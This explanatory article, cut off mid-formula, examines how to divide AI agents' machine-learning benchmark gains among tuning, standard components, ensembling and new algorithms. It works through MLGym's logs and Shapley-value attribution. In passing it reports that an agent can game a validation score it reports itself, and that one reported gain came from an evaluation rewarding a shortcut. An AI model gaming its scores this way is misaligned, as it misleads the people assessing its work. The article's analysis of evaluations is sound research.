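# Hyperparameter tuning, ensembling and new algorithms in AI agents' machine learning competition results

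## Machine learning competitions, AI agents and the changes agents make

A machine learning competition poses a prediction problem, supplies data, and ranks entrants by a score that a fixed program computes from their submissions. People have competed for years on Kaggle, a website that hosts these contests and awards medals for high places. More recently, researchers have entered AI agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code in a loop to complete a task. An agent's scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a search procedure. Agents often finish with a better score than they started with. The improvement can come from adjusting settings, replacing a weaker model with a well-known one, averaging several models, or using a method nobody had used before, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

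In CIFAR-10, for example, a program must sort small photographs into ten classes. The task consists of the photographs, a metric (the share of images classified correctly) and usually a baseline, the working program or score that the agent starts from and must beat. *MLGym* (Nathani, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a set of research tasks for agents, supplies a CIFAR-10 baseline with an accuracy of 49.71%, where random guessing would get 10%. According to PyPI's page for the Muon optimiser, a training algorithm published in 2024, human programmers have cut the time needed to reach 94% to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 processor. An agent could therefore nearly double the baseline's accuracy with existing methods.

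### Training, validation and test data

Organisers divide the data because a program that had seen every labelled image could memorise the labels. The program adjusts its model on the training data. The agent compares versions of the program on the validation data, called development data in some benchmarks. The final score comes from the test data, also called held-out data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) divide CIFAR-10 into 50,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and 5,000 held-out images. They describe using the test set only once as the textbook rule.

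Validation data cannot replace test data because the agent uses them to pick the winning model. On 5,000 images, a model whose true accuracy is 70% will often score half a point or a point too high or too low by chance (the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5000), or about 0.65 percentage points). If an agent tried fifty equally good versions with independent scores and kept the top scorer, that version's validation score would be about a point and a half above its true accuracy. Versions of one program tend to fail on the same images, so the real overestimate is smaller. This is overfitting to the validation data. Bertran and colleagues point out that heavily reused benchmarks have in practice suffered less from it than the theory allows.

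The two scores can also differ for reasons other than luck in selection. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can game a validation score it reports itself, that a bug can inflate the score, and that a new random split for each version adds noise. In the paper's own system, the agent trains on 80% of the labelled data. Another 10%, with labels hidden from the agent, guides the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program.

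### The agent loop

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, write the loop down as a short algorithm. AIDE is a scaffold for machine learning engineering that keeps every program tried so far in a tree. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model proposes a new program *s*, working from one earlier program and a summary of past attempts.
2. The scaffold runs the program and obtains a score *h*(*s*), for instance its validation accuracy.
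3. The scaffold stores the program and its score in the tree.
4. A hard-coded rule selects the program to build on next.

After the last round, AIDE returns the program with the highest *h*(*s*). On CIFAR-10, the model might draft a two-layer network in round one, fix a crash caused by mismatched array sizes in round two, and add random mirror-flips of the training images in round three. AIDE's prompt for improving a working program instructs the model to make exactly one "atomic" change, such as a different optimiser, so that anyone can see the effect of that change in the next score.

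Other scaffolds constrain the agent less. The agent in MLGym issues one shell command at a time, for at most 50 steps, and can make many changes between scorings. Hambardzumyan and colleagues keep a population of programs and sometimes ask the agent to merge two of them. In all these loops, selection depends only on the score, so a gain of a given size counts the same whether it comes from a lucky random seed, a better learning rate or a new loss function.

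### Three benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Much of the early evidence on what agents change comes from three benchmarks.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent the description and dataset of one of 75 past Kaggle competitions, and the agent submits a file of predictions. Grading code scores the file and ranks it against the human entrants on the competition's private leaderboard.

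In MLGym, the agent receives a task description, a command line and, for most of the 13 tasks, baseline code. Depending on the task, it submits a trained model, a program or a set of predictions. MLGym compares the agent's score with the baseline's and with the scores of other language models in the same scaffold.

*MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from seven research competitions held at machine learning conferences. The agent receives starter code with a baseline and submits an edited copy, in which it may change only the folder that holds the method. Scores are scaled so that the baseline is 0 and the best human entrant is 100.

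The benchmarks also differ in what the agent learns about its test score while it works. The checking tool in MLE-bench checks a submission's format but returns no score, so the agent has to set aside its own validation data. Zhang and colleagues let the agent measure itself on development data, then run the version that did best there on a hidden test set. MLGym has a "validate" command that returns the test set score as often as the agent asks. The test set therefore serves as a validation set, and some of a reported gain may be luck, as in the fifty-version example.

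### Four kinds of change, on one image classifier

Suppose the baseline for CIFAR-10 is a network with two convolutional layers, which scan each image with small learned filters. The program shows the network a batch of images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then works out the gradient *g*, the direction in which a change to the weights *w* would raise the loss fastest, and steps the other way:

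*w* ← *w* − *η* *g*

The number *η* is the learning rate, a hyperparameter that a person or an agent has to choose before training begins. The batch size and the number of passes over the data are also hyperparameters.

**Tuning** changes such numbers without changing the algorithm. For example, an agent might lower *η* from 0.1 to 0.03, double the batch size, or train for sixty passes instead of the baseline's twenty.

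**A standard component** is a published model, loss or training technique used without modification. The agent might replace the two-layer network with ResNet-18, an image network available with weights already trained on a larger photograph collection. It might replace the plain update with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. These changes can alter both the code and the score a great deal, but the ideas come from the literature.

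**Ensembling** combines the predictions of several trained models into one. The agent trains five copies of the network from different random starting weights and averages the probabilities they assign to each class:

*p*(class | image) = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄ + *p*₅) / 5

Mistakes that the five copies do not share partly cancel out. Each copy still learns the same way the baseline did, and the program now takes five times as much computation to train and run.

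**A new algorithm** is a change to how the model learns or computes that is neither a known method nor a plain combination of known methods. Muon was a new algorithm when it appeared. It treats a layer's gradient as a matrix *G* and, as lucaslingle explains in *AdamW or Muon?*, replaces it with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix. The singular value decomposition *G* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ splits the gradient into directions and their strengths Σ, and Muon drops the strengths and uses *UV*ᵀ for the step. It therefore moves equally far along all of these directions, whereas plain gradient descent moves furthest along the few strongest, whatever the value of *η* in the original formula.

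Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *AI4AI-Bench*. They define a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given, and an algorithmic change as one that rewrites the loss or the update. They add that the size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the algorithm, since one line can replace a learning rule and a thousand-line reorganisation can leave it untouched. A submission can change both the algorithm and its hyperparameters, because a new loss usually brings a new setting.

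Their distinction differs from the four kinds above in a way that affects how to read any count, because a submission can change the learning algorithm without containing anything new. For example, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam changes the update rule, and therefore how the model learns, but Adam is a standard component.

### Borderline cases

A learning-rate schedule is a rule that varies *η* during training, for example by raising it over the first few hundred steps and then lowering it towards zero. The schedule is one more setting in the CIFAR-10 task, but it can be the thing under study in a task about optimisers. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 140 tasks, in each of which the agent tries to improve one component. It restricts the batch size and the number of passes to fixed ranges so that every method trains under the same conditions, but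 leaves the schedule open in optimiser tasks, as part of the method. In one task the agent designs only the schedule for training a language model, including the warm-up, the shape of the decay and the horizon, and competes with three existing schedules.

The organisers of AlgoPerf, a contest between training algorithms, made a similar choice. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) explains that entrants define the learning-rate schedule as part of the algorithm they submit, while the model and the data pipeline stay fixed. Classifying a change to a schedule therefore requires knowing the task. Lowering the peak of an existing schedule from 0.1 to 0.03 is tuning in any task, but a new formula for the schedule's shape could count as a new algorithm if the task is about schedules.

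Combinations of known methods are harder to classify. Muon uses Newton–Schulz iteration, a numerical routine that approximates the semi-orthogonal matrix with little computation, and Nesterov-style momentum, which carries earlier gradients into the current step. Both are older than Muon, so a strict reader could call it a combination of known methods. There is a better case for calling it new, because the parts together produce an update that neither produces alone. ResNet-18 with Adam is different because each part does the job its inventors published it for. Many agent submissions fall between these examples. The experts who assessed submissions for Lyu and colleagues objected when agents mixed ingredients from the baselines they had been shown and presented the mixture as new. Another panel might have accepted some of the same programs as new, so any count of "new" methods depends partly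 on who classifies them.

Whether an algorithm counts as new also depends on the date. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, now includes the optimiser Muon. An agent that calls Muon in 2026 is using a standard component, although its arithmetic has not changed since it was new.

### Why the distinction matters

Tuning and ensembling improve one entry, but a better training algorithm can be used in every later training run. This is the central argument of Chi and colleagues, who write that a Kaggle submission is a set of predictions for one fixed dataset and adds nothing to the next training run, whereas people worked out Adam once and have used it ever since. Similarly, the optimiser Muon came out of a contest to train a small GPT-style language model as fast as possible, as varunneal recounts in a blog post, and the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and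 GLM 4.5 later adopted it.

AlgoPerf directly tests for this kind of reuse. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) describes nine workloads, including speech recognition, translation and medical scan reconstruction. The organisers measure how long each submitted algorithm takes to reach a target on each workload, so settings that happen to suit one dataset are of limited use.

Settings and new methods differ only in degree in how reusable they are. Good settings can sometimes be reused with a different algorithm. For example, PyTorch offers an adjustment to Muon that lets users keep the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Lyu and colleagues caution that it is common for a new method to help at small scale and stop helping at a larger one. A method's novelty therefore doesn't guarantee that it can be reused, and reuse has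 to be tested separately.

AI companies have a further reason to care how an agent got its score. Chan and colleagues suggest using MLE-bench to measure model autonomy for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and mention similar uses under Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. One worry behind such tracking is that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. A medal won by averaging known models is evidence that an agent can do an engineer's work, which could itself speed up research, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent can find a better way to train the next model.

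## How a score gain can be divided among kinds of change

Suppose an agent uses ten edits to raise an image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 80%. Nine of them change settings, and one replaces the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). Three researchers could attribute 90%, 60% and 3% of the improvement to tuning and all be right, because they would be measuring different quantities.

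The 90% is a count share, the fraction of edits or submissions that belong to one kind of change. It describes how the agent spent its effort and depends on what the researcher counts. If the agent tried twelve changes of settings and eight architectures and kept ten of these edits, tuning could make up 90% of the edits it kept but only 60% of those it tried.

A gain share is the fraction of the score improvement that one kind of change accounts for. It can differ greatly from the count share, because a single edit may raise the score more than all the others together. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports an extreme case from methods that improve agents by evolving written instructions. A single sentence reproduced a large reported gain, but the gain vanished when the researchers fixed the evaluation, which had been rewarding a shortcut.

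### The order of credit

To work out a gain share, a researcher has to score programs that the agent may never have run, such as the old network with only the settings changed. Suppose the scores are these:

| Program | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 |
| Tuning alone | 78 |
| New architecture alone | 76 |
| Both | 80 |

Tuning alone adds 8 points and the architecture change alone adds 6, but together they add 10 rather than 14 because their effects overlap. Perhaps the baseline trains too slowly and either change fixes most of that, so adding the other helps less.

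If the researcher credits tuning first, tuning gets 78 − 70 = 8 of the 10 points and the architecture gets the remaining 2. If the researcher credits the architecture first, it gets 6 points and tuning gets 80 − 76 = 4. The same four scores therefore give tuning either 80% or 40% of the gain, depending on the order. A run log records only the order in which the agent happened to work, so adding up the rises in the log credits the overlap between the two changes to whichever came first.

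Studies that vary one ingredient at a time have the same problem. Adding each ingredient separately to the baseline gives gains that sum to 14 points, and removing each from the final program gives losses that sum to 6, but the actual gain was 10. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of overlap among well-known improvements to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that training would need 21.7 times less computation than with the LSTM, an older type of network, but the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9.

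Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, applied the tuning-first order to an agent. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, edited the training program of a small language model in runs of about 100 five-minute experiments. In some runs it could change anything, and in others it was instructed in the prompt not to change the architecture. Wijaya credited tuning with the improvement from the default program to the best tuning-only result, and architecture with any further improvement by the unrestricted agent.

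On English text, the default program scored 1.153 bits per byte (lower is better), the tuning-only agent 1.147 and the unrestricted agent 1.123. Tuning therefore accounted for 19% of the gain and architecture for 81%. On SMILES, a notation for molecules as strings of characters, the tuning-only agent scored better than the unrestricted one (0.581 against 0.586), so tuning's share was 151% and architecture's was −51%, although the negative share was not statistically significant.

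A share can exceed 100% because Wijaya compared two searches rather than two ingredients of one program. Both agents had the same number of experiments, so every experiment on architecture left one fewer for tuning. The gain can't be divided in the reverse order, with architecture first and then tuning, because the only runs that varied architecture alone sampled it at random, without the agent. The 81% also isn't a share for new algorithms, since at least two of the four architectural changes that helped on all three kinds of data, grouped-query attention and gated feed-forward layers, were already well established.

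Another way to avoid choosing an order is to start both searches from the same point. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) took the first architecture a language model proposed and compared tuning its training recipe with searching for a better architecture. Tuning helped on all six tasks, but architecture search helped far more on five of them. The two gains were measured separately, so they need not add up to the gain from doing both.

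### The Shapley average

The usual way to remove the dependence on order is to average over all orders. In the example, tuning gets (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 points and the architecture gets (2 + 6) / 2 = 4, which is where the 60% came from. These averages are Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised them in the early 1950s for dividing what a group of players earn together. For a set *N* of *n* changes, the value of change *i* is

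*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* of the other changes, |*S*| is the number of changes in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the score of the program with exactly those changes. The second bracket is what change *i* adds to that program. The first is the fraction of all *n*! orders in which the members of *S*, and no others, come before *i*. With two changes both weights are ½, so tuning gets ½(78 − 70) + ½(80 − 76) = 6.

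*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to credit language models that work together, lists the four conditions that single out this formula:

- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Interchangeable contributors get equal shares.
- A contributor that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- When two games are combined, the shares combine in the same way.

Researchers have used the method to divide progress in AI among its causes. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that algorithms were roughly as important as computing power for image classification. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found weak evidence that computing power has mattered more than algorithms for language models since 2014.

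The average still relies on a convention, because it splits the 4 overlapping points equally between tuning and architecture, and the four scores don't show that this split is correct. It also requires 16 programs for four kinds of change and 1,024 for ten separate edits, and some of those programs may not run.

Researchers must also choose what "tuning alone" means. They can copy the final program's settings onto the old network, which explains what a particular run did, or tune the old network afresh, which measures what tuning could have done. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice affects which settings get credit. For one language model, copying the final values gave most of the credit to the initial learning rate. Retuning gave equal credit to the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum, because tuning either would have improved the model by a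 similar amount.

### Shares of the variance

The 3% comes from a different calculation, which uses every trial and asks why the scores differ. The researcher groups the trials, for instance by architecture, and computes eta squared:

*η*² = SS_between / SS_total = Σ *n_g*(*x̄_g* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x_j* − *x̄*)²

The top line is the between-group sum of squares. It multiplies the squared distance between each group's mean *x̄_g* and the overall mean *x̄* by the number of trials *n_g* in the group, then adds the results. The bottom line adds up the squared distance of every score *x_j* from the overall mean.

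In the example, the old network scored 70 and 78 and the new one 76 and 80. The group means are 74 and 78, the overall mean is 76, and *η*² is 16/56, or 29%. If the agent had also run four trials on an unsuitable third network, which scored 41, 43, 45 and 47, the overall mean would drop to 60 and *η*² would rise to 2,064/2,124, or 97%. Tuning, which here means differences within an architecture, would account for the other 3%.

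The best program is still the one that scored 80, and its 10-point gain over the baseline has the same causes as before. The four bad trials changed the variance share because low scores add to variance just as high scores do. A high *η*² for architecture means that a poor choice of architecture could have lowered the score a great deal, and an agent may have avoided that loss by keeping the baseline's network. The same caution applies to *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), where architecture explains 94% of the variance in agents' trials on a video task.

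Wever and colleagues give an example of two settings that each add exactly 1 to the score at their best value. One has two possible values. If the other has ten, and all values are equally likely, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09. The variance measure therefore rates the two-valued setting as nearly three times as important, although tuning either one can raise the score by the same amount. The variances are also unchanged when the baseline already uses the best values and tuning could add nothing.

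### Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Researchers often tune a new method and compare it with a baseline they didn't tune. In the example, they would report 80 against 70 and credit the new architecture with 10 points. An equal-tuning control gives the baseline the same tuning effort, so the comparison becomes 80 against 78. This is the same as crediting architecture last. It can seem harsh on the new method, but it measures what the method adds beyond what anyone could get by tuning the old network.

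*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) states that optimisers should be given comparable tuning budgets. A strong AdamW baseline needs suitable values for many settings, including learning rate, warm-up length and batch size. Copying AdamW's settings to a new optimiser can be unfair to the new optimiser.

Human researchers have used this control before. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM, a network design from 1997, against two newer ones: the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automatic search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay and several other settings for each design, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. They tested the models on a collection of text called Penn Treebank and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word.

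In the earlier publications, the highway network had a perplexity of 65.4, against 69.0 for an LSTM of similar size. After tuning, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2, so the highway network went from 3.6 points ahead of the LSTM to 3.9 behind. Melis and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds and judged a gap of 1.0 to be reliable. The LSTM's lead over NAS was larger, at 1.4, but they had tried the LSTM at three depths and NAS at only one. When both had a single layer, they were 0.2 apart. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the newer designs had no advantage than that the LSTM was better than NAS. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported that a carefully tuned LSTM beat more complex designs.

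Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found something similar in metric learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together. Many papers had reported relative improvements of over 100% on the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues tuned 13 losses and one variant automatically, with 50 rounds each on validation data, and then trained each ten times with its best settings. On bird photographs the contrastive loss had the highest precision, at 68.1%. On cars the best newer loss reached 85.5% against 81.8% for the contrastive loss, an improvement far short of doubling.

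Unequal tuning was only part of the cause. Some papers had used a stronger pretrained network than their competitors, so some of the gain they credited to a new loss came from a standard component. Most papers had also selected models on the test set. Musgrave and colleagues' own comparison was not fully equal either, because they tuned only the settings of each loss and used one fixed learning rate for the main network.

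More recent studies show the same problem in work on large language models. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) examined LoRA, which adapts a large model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Of 64 papers proposing improvements to LoRA, 46 presented results at a fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned nine of the variants and plain LoRA separately, the best results of all ten were within 1–2% of each other. In one test, the best learning rates of plain LoRA and one variant differed tenfold, so a comparison at a single rate could favour either.

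New methods sometimes keep part of their advantage over a well-tuned baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives, several of which had been reported to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW, and for the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times. Muon was among the fastest, though its gain was smaller than previously reported.

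These cases show that a gain over an untuned baseline is weak evidence for a new method. They don't show how often gains in human research come from tuning, because researchers tend to re-evaluate fields where they already suspect a problem. Agents often start from untuned baselines. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), which tests agents that tune software for running language models, one piece of code was 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline.

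### Code versions, reruns and coders

Calculating a gain share requires the intermediate versions of the code, because without them nobody can build a program with the new settings but the old network. Wijaya released the code versions and the differences between them for all 3,106 experiments, so others can try dividing the gain differently. Calculating a variance share requires the score and group of every trial, including the failures. An equal-tuning control doesn't require the agent's history, but it does require a baseline that runs and enough computing power to tune it.

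Reruns matter most when the credited gain is small. Suppose each program's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each program is run once, the architecture's 2-point gain over the tuned baseline has a standard error of 1.4 points. Five runs of each reduce it to about 0.6. *The Resolution Hypothesis* concludes that typical differences between methods for evolving agents are too small for current evaluations to identify, so dividing such a difference further would mean little.

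Count shares depend on people, or language models, who label each edit, and borderline cases leave room for disagreement. Raw agreement can flatter them. If two coders each label 80% of edits as tuning, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Coders who agree on 84% of the edits would have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

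Coders can also be biased. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a census of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems, checked its own codes on a random sample and found that it had credited papers with one kind of evaluation too often and recorded gaps too rarely. A similar bias in labelling agents' edits, such as a tendency to call unfamiliar techniques new, would shift every count share based on the labels. Two coders with the same bias could still have a high kappa.

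## MLGym: what its run logs support

The abstract of the MLGym paper, released in February 2025 by Nathani and colleagues, says that agents improved on the baselines "usually by finding better hyperparameters" and produced no new hypotheses, algorithms or architectures. "Usually" implies that better hyperparameters accounted for most of the improvements, but neither of the paper's two analyses of the run logs sorts changes by type, so the claim seems to rest on the researchers' general impression of the runs. It is probably right for some of the tasks, and the scores and starting programs suggest which ones.

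### Models, scaffold and limits

Nathani and colleagues ran five models from 2024 on the 13 tasks, which they call MLGym-Bench. The models were OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All five used the same scaffold, adapted from SWE-Agent, a software engineering agent. Each model tried each task four times, for a total of 260 runs of at most 50 steps each.

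Several features of this set-up made small changes easier than large ones. The scaffold showed the model only its five most recent commands and their results. Nathani and colleagues had built a memory tool and a literature search tool but withheld both in the experiments they report. They observe that an agent without the memory tool can lose track of its older experiments and adjust only its latest configuration. They also stopped any training command after 30 or 40 minutes, depending on the task, so that an agent couldn't raise its score simply by enlarging the model. However, the instructions to the agent suggested comparing different algorithms.

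The paper also proposes six levels of research ability:

- **Level 0:** reproducing existing papers
- **Level 1:** improving on a baseline that is below the state of the art
- **Level 2:** matching the state of the art without having seen the method that achieved it
- **Level 3:** contributing a new method good enough for a leading conference
- **Level 4:** making a contribution worthy of a best paper award
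- **Level 5:** pursuing a research agenda over weeks, months or years

MLGym-Bench targets only Level 1, where an agent can succeed by tuning alone.

### What the two analyses count

The first analysis sorts the agents' 7,753 commands by type:

| Command type | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 3,708 | 47.8 |
| Run a Python program | 1,458 | 18.8 |
| Validate (get the test score) | 1,066 | 13.7 |
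| View a file | 835 | 10.8 |
| Other shell commands | 449 | 5.8 |
| Submit | 226 | 2.9 |
| Search files | 11 | 0.1 |

(The paper's text gives the share for Search as 1%, but 11 commands are only 0.14% of the total.)

An Edit command replaces a range of lines with new text. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.03 counts as one Edit, and so does writing a new loss function, so the 48% that are Edits could be almost any mix of tuning and new algorithms. The low figure for Search is no more informative, because Search commands only look for words or file names in the agent's own workspace, and agents had no tool for searching the literature.

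The counts give a rough idea of how much the agents experimented. They average about 14 edits, six Python commands and four validations per run across 260 runs. The automatic tuner that Melis and colleagues used on the LSTM needed about 1,500 trials. One Python command can try many settings in a loop, so six commands may mean more than six trials. But if most commands trained a single model each, the agents weren't searching systematically for good settings. They were more likely starting with settings that the language model had already learned work well, then adjusting them a few times.

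The second analysis covers 220 run logs from 11 tasks and records how the runs ended. In the other two tasks, Fashion MNIST and the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run produced a valid submission. Three quarters of the errors that ended a run were evaluation errors, usually caused by a missing or wrongly formatted submission. Nathani and colleagues call a run "failed" if it ended in an error before getting any valid score, and "incomplete" if it had at least one valid score before the error. GPT-4o failed most often, and agents had the most trouble with language modelling and the reinforcement learning tasks. The analysis doesn't show whether successful runs got their scores through tuning, ensembling or new algorithms.

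The appendices break the same counts down by task and add costs and rankings. Nathani and colleagues' project page describes the agents as repeatedly inspecting code, editing it, training models and evaluating them. Neither the appendices nor the project page sorts edits into tuning, standard components and new algorithms. The clearest example of tuning is in a pair of appendix screenshots, where an agent looks up its best training configuration in the memory tool and continues from there, but the agents in the scored runs didn't have that tool.

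### The scores

The next table shows, for each task, the baseline and the best score any of the five models reached in its four runs. Lower scores are better for language modelling and 3-SAT.

| Task and measure | What the agent starts from | Baseline | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Network the paper doesn't describe | 0.497 | 0.895 |
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy | Two-layer convolutional network | 0.783 | 0.945 |
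| MS-COCO captions, BLEU | Image encoder and text decoder | 0.279 | 0.298 |
| MNLI, accuracy | Pretrained BERT | 0.525 | 0.838 |
| House prices, R² | Ridge regression | 0.880 | 0.931 |
| Language modelling, loss | NanoGPT | 4.673 | 3.966 |
| Breakout, score | PPO | 48.8 | 71.4 |
| Mountain Car, reward | PPO | 33.8 | 96.3 |
| Meta Maze, return | PPO | 15.7 | 48.6 |
| 3-SAT, seconds | Random choice of variable | 16.2 | 13.7 |
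| Prisoner's Dilemma, reward | Opponent's code | 2.372 | 2.632 |
| Battle of the Sexes, reward | Opponent's code | 1.023 | 1.444 |
| Colonel Blotto, reward | Opponent's code | −0.248 | 0.576 |

These are best attempts chosen by test score, so luck has inflated them somewhat. The effect is small on CIFAR-10, where four runs with four validations each give a model about 16 chances. At 89.5% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error is 0.3 points, so picking the best of 16 equally good programs would add only about half a point to a 40-point gain.

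Agents didn't always submit their best attempt, and sometimes the resulting drop in score was far larger than chance would explain. Claude's best captioning attempt scored 0.298 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with human captions, but its best final submission scored 0.125, well below the baseline. Llama was the only model to submit a captioning program that beat the baseline.

### Where tuning is a plausible explanation

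**MNLI** is the clearest case. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The agent receives BERT, a 2018 language model, with code for training it further on this task, and the description asks for good hyperparameters and a good training strategy. Four of the five models ended between 81.9% and 83.8%. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) later reported an average of 83.4% with Qwen3-4B, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The narrow range suggests that BERT can reach about 83% with reasonable settings and that the starting program had poor ones. Results would probably have varied more if the agents had been inventing methods. Tuning could therefore explain the entire gain, but this is weak evidence of what agents prefer to do, since they were told to tune.

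Tuning could also explain much of the improvement in **language modelling**. The starting program is version 8 of the code from the GPT speed contest that produced Muon. People had already worked hard on its algorithm, so known methods could improve it less than the programs in the other tasks. But contestants train on eight H100 GPUs and an MLGym agent had two GPUs, so the original settings may not have suited the new hardware well. The baseline also used only 20 of the 40 minutes allowed. An agent could adjust the batch size and train for twice as long without changing the algorithm. The best result, from o1-preview, halved the perplexity from 107 to 53 (*e*^4.673 and *e*^3.966). The agent may also have changed the architecture. In an appendix, Nathani and colleagues link the high failure rate on this task to the complex architectural decisions it requires, which suggests that tuning may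 not be the whole explanation.

The three reinforcement learning tasks start from PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a game or control problem from rewards. PPO's results depend heavily on its many settings, so tuning could plausibly explain even the near-tripling of the score on Mountain Car. Bad changes can lower the score just as much, and GPT-4o's best attempt on the same task scored −216.

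### Where standard components are more likely

Known methods are enough to reach even Claude's 89.5% on **CIFAR-10**. Lightning AI's *PyTorch Lightning CIFAR10 ~94% Baseline Tutorial* reaches 92–93% with a lightly adapted ResNet-18 after 20 to 30 passes over the data. Whether tuning alone could have reached 89.5% depends on the starting network. The baseline score was below 50%, which suggests that this network was very small or barely trained. Longer training might raise such a network to GPT-4o's 73.3%, but Claude seems more likely to have reached its score with a deeper standard network.

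The **house price** baseline leaves even less room for tuning. It uses ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and the strength of that penalty is its only important setting. Nathani and colleagues did very little to prepare the input features. Better features or a standard model such as boosted decision trees would be the obvious way to raise R² from 0.880 to 0.931. For **Fashion MNIST**, the description allows agents to change both the architecture and the hyperparameters, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

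### Heuristics and game strategies

Four of the tasks are poorly described as tuning. In one of them, 3-SAT, a solver has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. MLGym supplies a solver based on DPLL, an algorithm that picks a variable, tries a value and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. The agent can't edit the solver and writes only the rule for picking the next variable. The baseline rule picks at random, and o1-preview's best rule cut the solving time for 100 formulas by 16%. Such a rule is a small algorithm, but it may not be new. Picking the variable that appears most often, for example, is a textbook idea, and a rule like that would count as a standard component.

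In the three games, the agent writes a strategy against a fixed opponent whose code it can read. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma opponent mixes random moves with reactions to the previous round, over 20 rounds. Nathani and colleagues say that these tasks measure how well a model understands and exploits the opponent's code. The agent has to work out a strategy before it can adjust any numbers in it, such as how many troops to send to each battlefield in Colonel Blotto. If tuning explained every gain on the other nine tasks, "usually" would still be accurate for the benchmark as a whole, though the majority is smaller with house prices and CIFAR-10 in doubt.

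### Weak baselines

The abstract also states that agents didn't find "substantial improvements". This is hard to square with a 40-point rise on CIFAR-10 unless "substantial" means an advance on the state of the art, which the rise wasn't. Much of the rise reflects how poor the baseline was. When the starting point is a two-layer network, a linear model or a random rule, an agent that knows the standard methods doesn't need to invent anything, and with 50 steps and a 30-minute limit, trying would be risky. The results therefore don't show whether these models were incapable of new algorithms or merely had no use for them. Nathani and colleagues also didn't include an equal-tuning control, which would take little compute on MNLI and would settle most of the question.

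Agents do much worse when the baseline is strong. *ResearchGym*, a benchmark built from published research papers, starts agents from the baselines in the papers' own code repositories. An agent using GPT-5, a newer model than any in the MLGym paper, beat these baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations. In a single run, it did surpass the published solution to a task from a paper that a leading conference had highlighted in 2025. The tasks also differ from MLGym's in other ways, so the stronger baselines may not fully explain the low success rate.

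### Newer models on MLGym

The 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, because Cai and colleagues have since run newer models on MLGym, including GPT-5 and three sizes of the open model Qwen3. They had GPT-5 generate 555 practice tasks, collected about 34,000 logs of GPT-5 attempting them, and trained the Qwen3 models to imitate the best 17,000. They report that the stronger commercial models often failed by scoring below the baseline, which they attribute to a lack of exploratory creativity. They classified the commands and errors in the runs, much as the original analysis did, so their results don't show what kinds of change the newer models made.

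Their headline scores can't be set beside the older ones. MLGym summarises a model's results with a performance profile. For each task *t* where higher is better, it computes the ratio *r* of the best score in the study to the score of model *m*, and then the curve

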